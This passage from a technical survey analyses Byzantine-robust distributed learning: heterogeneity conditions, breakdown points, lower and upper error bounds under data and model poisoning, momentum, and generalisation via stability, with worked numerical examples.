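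The remaining factor of 4 comes from the lower bound. It disappears if workers 9 and 10 have their lowest loss at −z instead of 0. For B² = 2, the right answer is then 1 or −1, depending on which pair is poisoned. The best compromise is 0, with an excess loss of 0.5, which equals the guarantee for the trimmed mean with κ = 1/3. The poisoned workers again need only false data, so the same limit holds for data poisoning and model poisoning.

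The growth rate can also slow training. In the guarantee, each round removes a fraction (μ/L)(1 − κB²) of the error above its final level, instead of μ/L. In the mirrored example with B² = 2, the trimmed mean drops all four outer gradients near θ = 0 and returns θ/3, so training there is about three times slower than the curvature of the honest average loss would allow. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a different method could avoid this slowdown.

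### Why the usual estimate of B may be too high

Computing B exactly would require checking every possible model. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive an estimate from the shape of the losses. If every honest loss is convex with a smoothness constant of at most L_max, and the honest average loss satisfies the PL condition with constant μ, then the condition holds with

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

and G² equal to twice the average squared gradient of the honest workers at the best model θ*.

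The proof has three steps.

1. Split each worker's gradient into its value at θ* and its change since θ*. The squared length of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths, so this step introduces a factor of 2.
2. Use convexity and smoothness to bound the average squared change by 2L_max times the excess loss.
3. Use the PL condition to bound the excess loss by ‖∇Q(θ)‖²/(2μ).

In the two-worker example, L_max = 1 and μ = ½, so the estimate is B² = 3, while the true value is 1. The entire difference comes from the factor of 2 in the first step, which is unnecessary here because both gradients are zero at θ*. Without that factor, the formula gives L_max/μ − 1 = 1. Using 3 instead of 1 lowers the apparent breakdown point from one third to one fifth.

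The overstatement can be much larger. L_max is never smaller than μ, so the estimate is at least 1 even when all honest workers have identical losses and the true B is 0. If these identical losses are 100 times more curved in one direction than in another, the estimate is 199, which wrongly suggests that one poisoned worker in 201 could rule out any guarantee.

Gaucher and colleagues give an alternative that depends on how much the curvature differs between workers. If the honest losses are convex, their average is strongly convex, and no two workers' curvatures differ by more than Δ in any direction, then B² = 2Δ²/μ² is valid. This formula gives 0 for identical losses, but for the two workers above, where Δ = 1, it gives 8, which is worse than the first estimate. A server can use the smaller value because both are upper bounds.

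Differences in curvature between workers shrink as they draw more data points from the same distribution. Gaucher and colleagues show that Δ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, so this estimate of B² falls roughly as one over the number of points.

For regression with fresh data in every round, *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* derives a similar result from a statistical model in which each honest worker has its own true parameters and its labels contain random noise. In linear regression, the counterpart of B² is of order 1/τ, where τ is the number of samples per worker per round, so any fixed κ is acceptable once τ is large enough. The term that more data cannot remove is proportional to κ times the average squared distance between the workers' true parameters.

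This does not contradict Theorem 1. The analysis assumes that every honest worker's inputs have identity covariance, so with unlimited data all the linear-regression losses would have the same curvature. The hard cases in the lower bound depend on unequal curvatures, as does the two-worker example, in which one worker's only input is 1 and the other's is 0. For such workers, more samples of the same data would not reduce B.

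### The experiments of 2023

Allouah and colleagues tested the predicted drop in the breakdown point by training a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on a tenth of the MNIST digit images. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, so their data differed as much as possible. Between one and nine poisoned workers carried out a sign-flipping attack, sending gradients that pointed the wrong way. The server ran 500 rounds of gradient descent. In each round, it applied nearest-neighbour mixing to the gradients, then combined them using the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median.

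All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were poisoned. With ten honest workers, three poisoned ones make up 23% of the total and four make up 29%, so the experiment cannot locate the threshold more precisely. The paper's main text places the failure above one quarter, but its appendix says that it occurs even before one quarter.

A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish this value. Image pixels have a limited range, so the workers' gradients in logistic regression can only differ by a bounded amount. A valid ζ² therefore exists, although it may be huge. With B = 0, the theory then gives a finite guarantee for every share below one half. The observed errors were large enough to make the model useless, but this does not prove that a finite guarantee is impossible. Another method might also have withstood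 the attack.

A second calculation on the same task supports the new condition more directly. It compares the error bound that uses G and B with the one that uses a fixed limit, estimating the constants from gradients at 101 models on a straight line from the best model to a remote one with every parameter set to 10,000. The bound with a fixed limit is far larger. Neither set of constants is a proven bound, since the disagreement could be greater at models off the line. For each number of poisoned workers, the calculation also uses the pair of G and B that gives the smallest error, with B² restricted to values up to (n − 2f)/f, so it cannot independently predict the breakdown point.

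The other experiments used least-squares regression on mg, a small public dataset. Seven honest workers held one data point each, and three poisoned workers tried four attacks. Mixing with the trimmed mean still trained the model, but more slowly than without attackers. Theory that assumes a fixed limit ζ² cannot explain this result, because least squares generally has no such limit.

With 20 honest workers and between 1 and 19 poisoned ones, Allouah and colleagues then compared the measured loss with a bound derived from their estimate of B:

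(3κ/μ) · (average squared gradient of the honest workers at θ*).

The bound requires κ(3L_max/μ − 1) to be at most 1. The value used for κ was the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance observed in any round under any attack, which may be smaller than the coefficient a guarantee would need. The bound tracked the measured loss well when few workers were poisoned. When more than a quarter were poisoned, it exceeded the loss at the start of training and so was uninformative, though its curve still had a similar shape to the measured loss on a logarithmic scale.

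### Newer tests

Gaucher and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST, varying the heterogeneity and the number of poisoned workers. They tuned the strength of each attack to do as much damage as possible, which is a harder test than a single fixed attack. The final error rose with both the heterogeneity and the share of poisoned workers, and training failed at a smaller poisoned share when the workers' data differed more.

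This is consistent with the breakdown point falling as B grows. But more heterogeneous data usually also raises G, and a larger G alone can make the error unacceptable at a smaller poisoned share. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the differences in curvature while keeping the disagreement at the best model fixed.

The point of failure also depends on the method. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) returned to MNIST with ten honest workers and extreme heterogeneity, and found that clipping, which shortens long gradients before aggregation, can help or hurt. With three poisoned workers, a fixed maximum length protected training against sign flipping but failed completely when the attackers used false labels. A fixed maximum also breaks the robustness guarantee. If all honest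 workers send the same vector and it exceeds the maximum, their variance is 0, but the server still gets the wrong answer.

Their own version resets the maximum length in every round. The server finds the k longest vectors, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down, and shortens them to the length of the next longest. With two poisoned workers among ten, it shortens three vectors. This raises a rule's coefficient κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee. But accuracy improved in the experiments, most clearly when workers' data differed strongly and the poisoned share was close to the breakdown point.

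### When the starting gradient is limited

The 2024 paper explains this improvement by assuming that the honest workers' gradients at the starting model are bounded, which the lower bound does not assume. Under this assumption, adaptive clipping can achieve a smaller error than Theorem 1 would otherwise allow.

The example with flat middle losses shows why this is possible. If training starts at θ = 0 and workers 1 and 2 are honest, the honest average gradient there is −z. If its length is known to be at most 10, z can be at most 10, but the proof requires z to be arbitrarily large. More generally, if the starting gradient has a length of at most ρ, the PL condition limits the starting excess loss to ρ²/(2μ), so a server that returned the starting model would have a finite guarantee at any poisoned share. This bound does not show whether training can improve on that model.

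Adaptive clipping makes use of the good starting point by limiting how far attackers can push the model in each round. Because k is always at least f, the k + 1 longest vectors include at least one honest vector. After clipping, no vector is longer than the longest honest one.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) also replaces a limit at every model with one at the starting model. It bounds the largest distance there between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and an extended version lets this bound grow with the average gradient. Such a bound always exists because it concerns only one model. The convergence guarantee still depends on the bound's size, so a poor starting model weakens the guarantee.

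## What does gradient noise add, and how many steps does the best error take?

Workers usually estimate their gradients from a few randomly drawn data points, so honest workers send different vectors even when they all draw from the same data. An attacker can hide among these differences, just as it can hide among workers with unusual data. The resulting error can shrink to zero if the workers or the server average over many rounds. The lower bounds for noise therefore set a minimum number of rounds to reach a given error.

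### A rare value that may or may not be genuine

Suppose 1,000 workers share one data distribution and an attacker controls 100 of them. Each worker draws one data point x per round for T = 100 rounds. The loss is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean of the distribution. The server can compute x from the gradient θ − x, so it can recover at most 1,000 batches of 100 numbers, one batch per worker, and the attacker's 100 batches may be false.

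Farhadkhani and colleagues compare a distribution where x is always 0 with one where x is almost always 0 but occasionally large. The table gives their formulas for the loss (μ/4)(θ − x)², with the values for f/n = 0.1, T = 100, σ = 1 and μ = 2.

| Second distribution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Large value | (2σ/μ)·√(nT/(2f)) | 22.4 |
| Probability of drawing it in one round | 2f/(nT) | 0.002 |
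| Mean | (2σ/μ)·√(2f/(nT)) | 0.0447 |
| Variance | (4σ²/μ²)·(1 − 2f/(nT)) | 0.998 |
| Probability that a batch contains it | 1 − (1 − 2f/(nT))ᵀ | 18.1% |

The server sees some batches that contain the number 22.4. If attackers planted it, the right answer is 0. If honest workers drew it, the right answer is 0.0447. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.0224, which has an excess loss of 0.00025 in both cases. In general, this bound is

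(f/n) · σ²/(2μT).

The proof sketch in the paper's main text is missing a factor of 2. It gives the squared distance between the two means as (f/n)·4σ²/(μ²T), which would be 0.001 here, but the distance is 0.0447, and its square is 0.002. The appendix has the correct value.

Two further corrections each halve the bound but leave its order unchanged. The first is to use a loss with curvature μ, since the loss in the proof again has a curvature of only μ/2. The second is needed because the proof relies on a general result for attackers who can choose which samples to replace, whereas the poisoned workers are fixed before training. In the example, about 163 of the 900 honest batches would contain the large value. Since 100 attackers could not have planted that many, the server could identify the value as genuine. Making the value half as likely repairs the argument. The value's size then rises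 to 31.6, and about 86 honest batches contain it, a number that 100 attackers can usually imitate.

The bound shrinks as T grows because a longer batch gives each honest worker more chances to draw the large value. The value must then be rarer to keep the number of affected batches small enough to fake, which brings the two means closer together. With 10,000 rounds instead of 100, the original formula gives 0.0000025.

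### The minimum number of rounds

Some sampling error remains even without attackers, because nT random data points do not determine the mean exactly. This adds a classical lower bound of order σ²/(nμT). Together, the two bounds are of order

((1 + f)/n) · σ²/(μT).

The 1 stands for ordinary sampling error and the f for the attack. With 100 poisoned workers among 1,000, the attack accounts for nearly all of the total. Doubling the number of workers would halve the error if there were no attackers, but it barely changes the bound if a tenth of the new workers are also poisoned.

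For the noise to contribute at most ε to the excess loss, T must be at least of order ((1 + f)/n)·σ²/(με). Training also takes time when gradients are exact. Each round of gradient descent multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L, so reducing it from its starting value Q₀ to ε takes about (L/μ)·log(Q₀/ε) rounds. An earlier lower bound shows that first-order methods need this many rounds, up to a constant factor, on some smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition. The minimum is therefore of order

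((1 + f)/n) · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) · log(Q₀/ε).

Each term comes from a different problem, so strictly a method only has to satisfy the largest of the three bounds. The largest is at least a third of their sum, so adding them changes the bound by at most a factor of three.

If L/μ = 10, Q₀ = 1 and the target is ε = 0.001, the second term is about 69 rounds. Reducing ε to 0.0001 adds only 23 rounds to that term but multiplies the first term by ten.

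The noise term is a valid minimum for the count only if ζ = 0 or ε is at least about as large as the residual error, which is of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ when the honest workers' data differ. The proof's noisy problem has ζ = 0, but a guarantee that permits this residual error on every problem also permits it on this one. A smaller ε would be of little use anyway. In the lower bounds, the noise falls to the level of the residual error after roughly σ²/ζ² rounds, whatever the poisoned share. With σ² = 100 and ζ² = 1, that is about 100 rounds.

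### Why averaging over time works

A server that processes each round separately cannot benefit from longer training. Suppose each honest worker draws 3.16 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.316. In each round, about 90 of the 900 honest workers send a gradient based on 3.16. If the honest data were all 0s, 90 of the attackers could send the same gradients, and each round, viewed alone, would look the same as before. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 result showing that methods ignoring the order of the workers' messages have an error of order (f/n)·σ² that never vanishes.

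Averaging each worker's values over time, however, gives the server information that no single round contains. When the large values are genuine, each honest worker draws such a value about once every ten rounds, and its average is close to 0.316. When they are false, the same 90 workers average 3.16 and the honest ones average exactly 0.

Momentum makes each worker compute such an average. In every round, an honest worker updates

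mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ

and sends mᵢ, where gᵢ is its latest gradient. If the model stays still, the noise variance of mᵢ settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. This is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. The worker's true gradient passes through the average unchanged, so the differences due to heterogeneity remain.

The drawback is that the model moves while mᵢ still contains gradients from older models, so the server must take smaller steps as β approaches 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues set 1 − β = 18γL, where γ is the step size. For long training runs, their schedule keeps γ at 1/(18L) for the first half, so β = 0 and there is essentially no averaging. In the second half, γ shrinks and β rises. With L/μ = 10 and 10,000 rounds, β ends at about 0.82.

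Their proof tracks a quantity V, which is the excess loss plus two penalties. One is for the distance between the average honest momentum and the true gradient, and the other is for the variance of the honest momenta. With the trimmed mean and its proven coefficient λ, each round satisfies

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − μγ/3)·Vₜ + 27L·(λ + 1/(n − f))·σ²γ² + (3/2)·λζ²γ.

For a fixed step size, V settles where the reduction in the first term balances the two additions. Dividing the additions by μγ/3 gives that level:

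81·(L/μ)·(λ + 1/(n − f))·σ²γ + 9λζ²/(2μ).

The noise part is proportional to the step size γ, so it vanishes as γ goes to zero. The heterogeneity part does not depend on γ and is the residual error of the earlier upper bound.

With the decreasing steps, the method comes within ε of the residual error after a number of rounds of order

((1 + f)/n) · (L/μ) · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) · log(Q₀/ε),

provided that the poisoned share stays clear of one half. The previous best guarantee for PL losses needed order 1/√ε rounds even with exact gradients. For ε = 10⁻⁶, 1/√ε is 1,000, while log(1/ε) is about 14.

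The constants are again very loose. With L/μ = 1 and the numbers from the first example, the theorem's noise term is about 18.5 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.00025 in the lower bound as printed. The term would take about 7.4 million rounds to fall to 0.00025. These figures are a poor guide to training time in practice, since the constants were chosen for convenience in the proof.

### The missing factor L/μ

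Even ignoring constants, the upper bound's noise term is larger than the lower bound's by a factor of L/μ. The lower bound comes from a quadratic with the same curvature everywhere, for which L/μ = 1, so it cannot show how the number of rounds depends on this ratio.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is necessary for smooth PL losses and that a better lower bound would contain it. Their upper bound matches the best known result for this class without attackers (f = 0), so removing the factor would improve that result too. They also point out that, with exact gradients, the ratio L/μ affects PL losses differently from strongly convex ones. These observations make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

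### Counting gradient queries for other losses

Shi and colleagues study two other classes of losses, strongly convex ones and smooth ones that may be non-convex. The server receives only the output of an aggregation rule, with coefficient κ (which they write as ρδ), applied to the workers' messages. Honest workers may send combinations of all their past gradients, such as momentum. In one query, every honest worker draws one stochastic gradient.

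Here ε is the amount by which the unsquared gradient norm exceeds the residual error. The lower bound on the residual error is of order √κ·ζ for both classes. The table gives the minimum number of queries, up to constant factors. R is the distance from the starting model to the best one, and Δ is the starting excess loss.

| Losses | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | κσ²/ε² + σ²/((1 − δ)nε²) + √(L/μ)·log(μR/ε) |
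| Smooth, possibly non-convex | LΔκσ²/ε⁴ + LΔσ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + LΔ/ε² |

In both rows, the second term comes from ordinary sampling error with (1 − δ)n honest workers, and the third is the number of steps needed to train with exact gradients. In the first row, the third term contains √(L/μ) instead of L/μ because faster methods exist for strongly convex losses.

The first term comes from the rule's inaccuracy. In the strongly convex case, the proof starts training at a model where the gradient is 2ε. Averaging m gradients leaves each worker's message with a variance of σ²/m. A rule with coefficient κ may therefore return 0, roughly speaking, as long as

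(2ε)² ≤ κσ²/m.

If it does, the server stays at the starting model, where the gradient is still twice the target. The method needs more than about κσ²/(4ε²) queries to avoid this, which is 313 for κ = 1/8, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. This threshold does not depend on the number of workers, because adding workers does not bring their individual messages closer together.

For non-convex losses, the proof uses a function in which each useful gradient reveals only the next coordinate in a chain of order 1/ε² coordinates. Noise hides that coordinate in most queries, so finding it takes on the order of σ²/ε² queries. An unfavourable aggregation rule can raise this to order κσ²/ε² when κ is large. Multiplying by the length of the chain gives the total number of queries, which has ε⁴ in the denominator.

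These bounds apply to the worst rule with a given κ. Shi and colleagues contrast them with a 2018 bound by Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li for the best rule that treats workers alike. For workers with the same data, its attack term is only δ²σ²/ε², and if δ = 0.01, δ² is a hundred times smaller than δ. The 2018 result also differs in assuming bounded stochastic gradients, which excludes the rare, very large values in the construction of Farhadkhani and colleagues. This resembles the earlier difference between limiting the average disagreement and limiting the largest one.

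### Accelerated methods that nearly match

To reach these bounds, Shi and colleagues combine Nesterov's acceleration with mini-batches in a method called Byrd-Nester. Nesterov's acceleration speeds up training by computing the next gradient slightly ahead of the current model, in the direction of the last step. Mini-batches reduce the noise because every worker averages m gradients before sending anything. One round of the strongly convex version goes as follows.

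1. The server sends the extrapolated model y to all workers.
2. Each honest worker averages m stochastic gradients at y and sends the result.
3. The server applies the aggregation rule and takes a step of size 1/L from y to obtain the new model.
4. The server extrapolates again, adding β times the change from the previous model to the new one.

The factor β is (√(L/μ) − 1)/(√(L/μ) + 1), or about 0.82 when L/μ = 100. A fixed batch size leaves an extra factor of log(1/ε) in the number of queries. The final version removes this factor by running in stages and doubling the batch size at each restart. When L/μ = 100, each stage after the first lasts 42 rounds. Early stages use few gradients because the model is still far from its target, and later stages use more because noise has become the main source of error.

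For strongly convex losses, the restarted method guarantees a gradient norm of at most

8√2 · √(L/μ) · √κ · ζ + ε

after a number of queries of order

√(L/μ) · log(LR/ε) + (L/μ)^(3/2) · (κ + 1/((1 − δ)n)) · σ²/ε².

This matches the lower bound only if L/μ counts as a constant, though Shi and colleagues call their match exact. The residual error has an extra factor of √(L/μ), and the noise term has an extra factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). With L/μ = 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000. Only the term for exact gradients has the right dependence on L/μ.

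The upper and lower bounds match more closely for smooth non-convex losses. A version of Byrd-Nester with ordinary momentum reaches a residual error of order √κ·ζ, but its query count has an extra term. The paper's third method uses the accelerated method to solve a series of strongly convex subproblems, and it matches all three terms of the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

So the question is settled, up to logarithms, for smooth non-convex losses when the server must work with the worst rule of a given κ. For strongly convex losses, it is settled only when L/μ is bounded. Neither result resolves the conjecture of Farhadkhani and colleagues, which concerns PL losses, a class between these two. A lower bound for all smooth non-convex losses may rely on losses that violate the PL condition, and one for strongly convex losses may be too weak for the larger PL class.

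### What happens without momentum

Many training programs send only the latest gradient. Ruan and colleagues analyse training with and without momentum when disagreement among honest workers may also grow with the gradient, at rate B. For smooth losses, the squared gradient norm settles at a value of the following order.

| Training method | Residual error |
|---|---|
| Latest gradient only | κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) |
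| With worker momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

A short calculation explains both formulas. Let g be the norm of the honest average gradient at the point where training stalls. Without momentum, the variance of the honest messages can reach G² + B²g² + σ². The worst rule with coefficient κ uses its whole permitted error to cancel the gradient, so training stalls when

g² = κ(G² + B²g² + σ²).

Solving for g² gives the first row. If κ = 1/8, B² = 4 and G² = σ² = 1, the result is 0.5. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the noise variance to about 1/19 and the result to about 0.26. As β approaches 1, the result approaches 0.25, the value in the second row.

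In these guarantees, momentum lowers the residual error but does not improve the order of the convergence rate. With or without momentum, the error above the residual level falls as 1/√T for smooth non-convex losses and as 1/T under the PL condition.

Matching lower bounds show that neither residual error can be reduced in general for these training methods with the step sizes and momentum schedules in the analysis. Both proofs rely on an artificial rule described earlier, so these bounds are weaker than a bound on all methods. Without momentum, the upper bound holds for every κB² below 1 if the steps are small enough, but with momentum it requires κB² to be below a smaller, unspecified constant.

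Experiments on the MNIST digits separate the two sources of error. Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network with 17 workers, at first without attackers, and compared robust rules with plain averaging over the honest workers. When the workers held very different data and each gradient used 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did noticeably worse than averaging. When the workers held similar data and each gradient used one image, the robust rules did much worse than averaging if they were run without momentum, but came close to it with momentum.

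They then gave the workers very different data, computed each gradient from a single image, and added four attackers. Momentum helped under every attack but still did worse than averaging over only the honest workers. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 with a larger network.

### Momentum in Byzantine-robust Muon

Malinovsky and colleagues study a version of the Muon optimiser in which the server uses a robust rule to combine the workers' momentum, then orthogonalises the result. Orthogonalising sets all nonzero singular values of each matrix to 1, so the step size η controls the step's length, and an attacker can mainly change its direction.

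The analysis measures gradients by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For non-convex losses, the guarantee contains a residual heterogeneity term

4cδζ/(1 − 4cδB),

where ζ and B now describe the average distance of honest gradients from their mean, without squaring. The factor cδ compares the rule's expected error with the average distance between pairs of honest vectors. If α = 1 − β is the weight of the newest gradient, the noise terms shrink roughly as √α, but this heterogeneity term does not shrink at all.

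The product cδ does not become small when few workers are poisoned, even though it contains δ. Suppose nine of ten workers send 0, one sends M, and one worker may be poisoned. If the worker sending M is poisoned, the honest workers all agree and the rule has to return 0. If that worker is honest and one of the workers sending 0 is poisoned, the rule receives the same vectors and still returns 0, but the honest average is M/9. The average distance between two honest vectors is 2M/9, so the error is half that distance. The same calculation gives a ratio of one half for any number of workers, so cδ is at least 1/2 and the guaranteed residual term is at least 2ζ. Squared distances give more weight to the outlier, which is why the coefficient κ can fall with the poisoned share. Malinovsky and colleagues derive separate guarantees with squared distances.

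Their result is an upper bound. They cite the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues to show that some error from heterogeneity is unavoidable, but say that bound does not prove their constant optimal.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 25 workers poisoned, Muon was more accurate than the three other update rules in the first comparison under all five attacks. Under an adaptive attack on a ResNet-18 network, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for the next best rule, which used only the signs of the momentum. All four rules used the same robust aggregation and worker momentum, so the difference came from the update and its tuning. These results do not show that the guarantee is tight.

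The same attack also shows that more averaging is not always better:

| Weight of the newest gradient (α) | Muon's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.0% |
| 0.3 | 82.7% |
| 1 (no averaging) | 73.4% |

The guarantee contains a similar trade-off. Lowering α reduces the noise but increases the term for error from outdated gradients, which is proportional to 1 + 4(1 − α)/α. This factor is about 10 for α = 0.3 and 130 for α = 0.03. Smaller steps can compensate, but they require more rounds, and these training runs lasted only 500.

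## How low can the error on unseen data go?

Users apply a trained model to new data, which it may fit worse than its training data. Suppose the honest workers together hold 100 numbers drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². The training loss is lowest when θ is the average of the 100 numbers, which is typically about 0.1 away from 0. Over many repetitions, the loss of this model averages 0.495 on its training data and 0.505 on new numbers. More training can't close the gap, because the model already fits the training data as well as possible.

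Let Q(θ) be the honest average loss on the training data, and let R(θ) be the expected loss on new data from the same honest sources. If R* and Q* are their minima, the trained model θ̂ satisfies

E[R(θ̂)] − R* ≤ E[R(θ̂) − Q(θ̂)] + E[Q(θ̂) − Q*].

The first term on the right is the generalisation error and the second is the optimisation error. In the example they are 0.01 and 0, and the left side is 0.005.

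The bounds in the earlier sections limit the excess of the honest average loss, so whether they apply to unseen data depends on where the training data comes from. If workers draw fresh data in every round, as in the main theorems of Farhadkhani and colleagues, Q and R are the same function and the bounds apply directly to new data. If workers reuse a fixed dataset, as they usually do, the bounds limit only the optimisation error.

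### The limit when all workers draw from one distribution

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study fixed datasets. Each of n workers holds m data points, and all honest data comes from the same distribution. (The paper uses the letters n and m the other way round.) The goal is to get close to the model θ* that minimises R. They prove that with d parameters, every method has a constant probability of missing θ* by a distance of at least order

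δ/√m + √(d/(nm)).

The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nm data points, which vanishes as more workers join. Adding workers does not change the first term if the poisoned share δ stays the same.

The proof uses the problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose the distribution has a standard deviation of 1, each worker holds 100 data points, and 10% of a very large number of workers are poisoned. The honest workers' averages then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A curve centred at 0 and one centred at 0.028 differ in about 11% of their area, which is the ratio of poisoned to honest workers. Whichever curve is true, the attacker can give the poisoned workers datasets whose averages fill in the missing part of the other curve. The server receives the same mixture in both cases, so its best answer is the midpoint, which is 0.014 from the true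 mean.

The two-situation argument applies here too, but the error falls faster as the poisoned share δ shrinks. Datasets of m points from the same distribution differ by chance, which gives the workers' training losses a heterogeneity of about ζ² = σ²/m. The general lower bound would then suggest a squared error of order δσ²/m, but here it is of order δ²σ²/m. The general bound relies on a small group of honest workers far from the rest, and such groups are rare when every worker's average follows the same bell curve.

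### The median and the trimmed mean compared

Yin and colleagues also prove guarantees for gradient descent with both rules when R is strongly convex. The table leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on d.

| | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed distance from θ* | δ/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m | δ/√m + 1/√(nm) |
| Assumption about the gradients | Limited skewness | Very large values are exponentially rare |
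| Needs an upper limit on δ | No | Yes |

The trimmed mean matches the lower bound in n, m and δ, provided that the server trims only a constant factor more than necessary. The median's error bound has an extra 1/m term because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Suppose each worker averages ten draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The median of such averages is about 0.967, so the server is off by 0.033 even with no attackers and unlimited workers. This difference shrinks as each worker gets more data, because the averages become more symmetric. The median's guarantee is therefore order-optimal only if each worker holds at least about as many data points as there are workers, so it is not order-optimal for a million phones with 50 messages each.

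When the honest averages follow a bell curve, though, the median can do better than the trimmed mean. In the example with 10% poisoned workers, attackers who send huge values move the median by 0.014, which equals the unavoidable error, and the trimmed mean by 0.021. The trimmed mean did better in the earlier example, where honest workers were split evenly between −1 and 1. Under a bell curve, many honest values lie near the middle, so a few poisoned values move the median only slightly.

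The trimmed mean's need for a limit on δ can also be avoided. In *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Zhao, Yu and Wan obtain the optimal dependence on the poisoned share for identically distributed data without knowing that share precisely.

Yin and colleagues' upper bounds on the error grow faster with the number of parameters than their lower bound does. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) improves this dependence with newer methods from high-dimensional statistics and achieves a nearly optimal rate for strongly convex losses.

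Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST digit images at random among 40 workers and poisoned 5% of the workers by changing every label y in their data to 9 − y. The test accuracy of a logistic regression model trained with the plain mean fell from 88.0% without attackers to 76.8% with them. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

The lower bound holds even if attackers can only falsify their data (data poisoning), while the guarantees hold even if attackers can send arbitrary vectors (model poisoning). For identically distributed data and strongly convex losses, the best achievable error on unseen data therefore depends on n, m and δ in the same way under both attacks, up to logarithmic factors.

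### Stability: how much one data point matters

Boudou and colleagues drop the assumption of identical distributions and study the generalisation error through algorithmic stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one data point of one honest worker changes the trained model's expected loss on any data point by at most ε.

Stability limits the generalisation error because a training point and a new point from the same source are interchangeable before training. If the model later has a lower loss on the training point, this must be because it trained on that point. Training on a point changes the loss by at most ε, so the generalisation error is also at most ε.

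The paper's sharpest results are for gradient descent with smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, the spectral rule that averages the n − f vectors that vary least. These results hold for smooth convex losses whose gradients have norm at most a constant C.

A single data point can matter a great deal, as in this example with three workers, one of them poisoned. Each worker holds 100 data points x, the loss is xθ, and C = 1, so the gradient is x at every θ. Worker 1 holds only 0s, worker 2 holds only −1s, and the attacker has filled worker 3's dataset with copies of 0.995. When the vectors are single numbers and n − f = 2, the rule averages the two closest.

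- Workers 1 and 3 are closest, at a distance of 0.995, so the server uses an average of 0.4975. After 100 rounds with step size 0.01, a model that starts at 0 ends at about −0.50.
- If one of worker 1's points changes from 0 to −1, its gradient becomes −0.01. Workers 1 and 2 are now closest, the average is −0.505, and the model ends at about 0.51.

Replacing one data point has moved the model by about 1. With plain averaging of all three vectors, it would have moved by 0.003.

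In general, one changed point can make the rule swap up to f of the n − f workers it averages. After T rounds with step size γ, the instability under data poisoning is at most

2γTC² · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)),

and Boudou and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. The second term also appears when there are no attackers, and it shrinks as workers collect more data. The first term doesn't. For strongly convex losses the instability stops growing with T, but a term from the poisoned workers remains.

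They trace the first term to the loss of co-coercivity, the property that keeps ordinary gradient steps on a smooth convex loss from moving two models further apart. A robust rule that preserved this property would remove the term, but they know of none.

### Attackers who react to a single data point

Model poisoning can cause more instability because the attackers see the honest workers' messages and can change their own in response. For example, suppose ten workers have the same loss xθ and two of them are poisoned. In the first run, four of the honest workers hold only 1s and the other four hold only −1s. The second run is the same except that one of worker 1's 100 data points is 0 instead of 1.

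In the first run, worker 1 sends 1 and each attacker sends a value just under 1.67. The eight vectors with the smallest variance are the attackers' two, the four 1s and two of the −1s, so the server uses an average of about 0.67. In the second run, worker 1 sends 0.99 and the attackers send enormous values. The rule discards these values, and the server uses the honest average of about −0.001. After 100 rounds with step size 0.01, the two models are about 0.67 apart. Under data poisoning, the upper bound for the same setting is 0.50.

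Part of the difference could come from the length of the vectors, since model-poisoning attackers may send 1.67, while in this analysis no data point can produce a gradient longer than C. However, the ability to react is enough on its own to separate the models. If the attackers send 1 whenever worker 1 sends 1, and −1 whenever it sends 0.99, the server uses averages of about 0.5 and −0.5. The models then end up about 1 apart, although a real data point could have produced each message.

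For model poisoning, Boudou and colleagues prove an upper bound with √κ in place of f/(n − f). Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule, the added instability in this bound is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). They prove a lower bound of that order only when at least a third of the workers are poisoned. For smaller shares, they prove one of order f/(n − 2f). The table gives the values for ten workers, without constant factors.

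| Poisoned workers | Data poisoning, f/(n − f) | Model poisoning, proven lower bound | √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The gap between 0.25 and 0.58 is therefore not established for two poisoned workers. The example shows that model poisoning causes more instability in that case, but the difference could be a constant factor that does not grow as the poisoned share shrinks. Boudou and colleagues leave this question open.

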